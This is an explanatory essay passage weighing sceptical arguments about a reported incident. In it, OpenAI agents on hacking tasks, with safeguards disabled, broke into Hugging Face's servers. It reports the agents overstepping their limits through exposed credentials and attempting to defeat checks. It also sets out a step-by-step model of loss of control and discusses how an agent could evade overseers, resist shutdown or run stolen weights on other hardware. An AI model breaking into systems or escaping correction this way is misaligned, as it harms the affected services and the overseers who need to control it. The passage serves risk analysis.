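Sceptics can point out that OpenAI chose a model trained to be unusually persistent, gave it hacking tasks that were sometimes impossible, switched off the usual safeguards and did not monitor its reasoning. OpenAI's own measurements suggest that the behaviour would have been far rarer in an ordinary product. They can argue that the break-in was a serious security failure with familiar causes, including exposed credentials and a shared service that did not keep its users apart, and that established engineering methods can fix them.

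The agents were also clumsy. Hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and many disabled themselves in failed experiments. Sceptics can reasonably doubt that such agents are close to outwitting everyone who might want to switch them off.

A company that describes its models as dangerous is also advertising how capable they are, which is another reason to treat such claims with caution. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted any part in it, and outside investigators later examined the agents' records.

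The sceptics' best argument is that a lasting loss of control requires every stage of the chain to go wrong. In an invented example, 10% of an agent's unapproved changes extend its reach, 10% of those persist or spread, overseers miss 20% of those, and correction fails for 1% of the missed changes. Only two changes in 100,000 would then lead to a lasting loss. Better safeguards at any stage would reduce that number further.

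But more capable agents could raise all four probabilities together. They would find more ways to extend their reach, leave more useful things for later agents, hide those things better and be harder to remove. Doubling all four probabilities multiplies the result by 16, to 32 in 100,000. Loss of control would also be more likely at a laboratory whose agents make millions of changes.

Sceptics sometimes reply that an agent would need almost magical abilities to resist everyone who wanted to stop it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects to the word "magic", because people once used it to dismiss the idea of spending billions on computing power for AI, and companies then spent that money by ordinary means. This is a good reason not to rule out future abilities, but it does not show that agents will acquire the ones they would need to resist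 being stopped.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national security priority. Sceptics can accept this and still point out that the 5% figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the probability.

An agent's hardest obstacle may be its dependence on hardware. Somebody else owns the computers it runs on and can switch them off, so to survive a determined shutdown it would need a copy of its weights and somewhere else to run them. According to the international report, models in earlier tests could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. Even in July, OpenAI saw no sign that its agents had opened an ordinary Hugging Face account, although they had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Agents that can break into servers may not need to rent them, but running a large model undetected on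 stolen hardware is much harder than running a script there.
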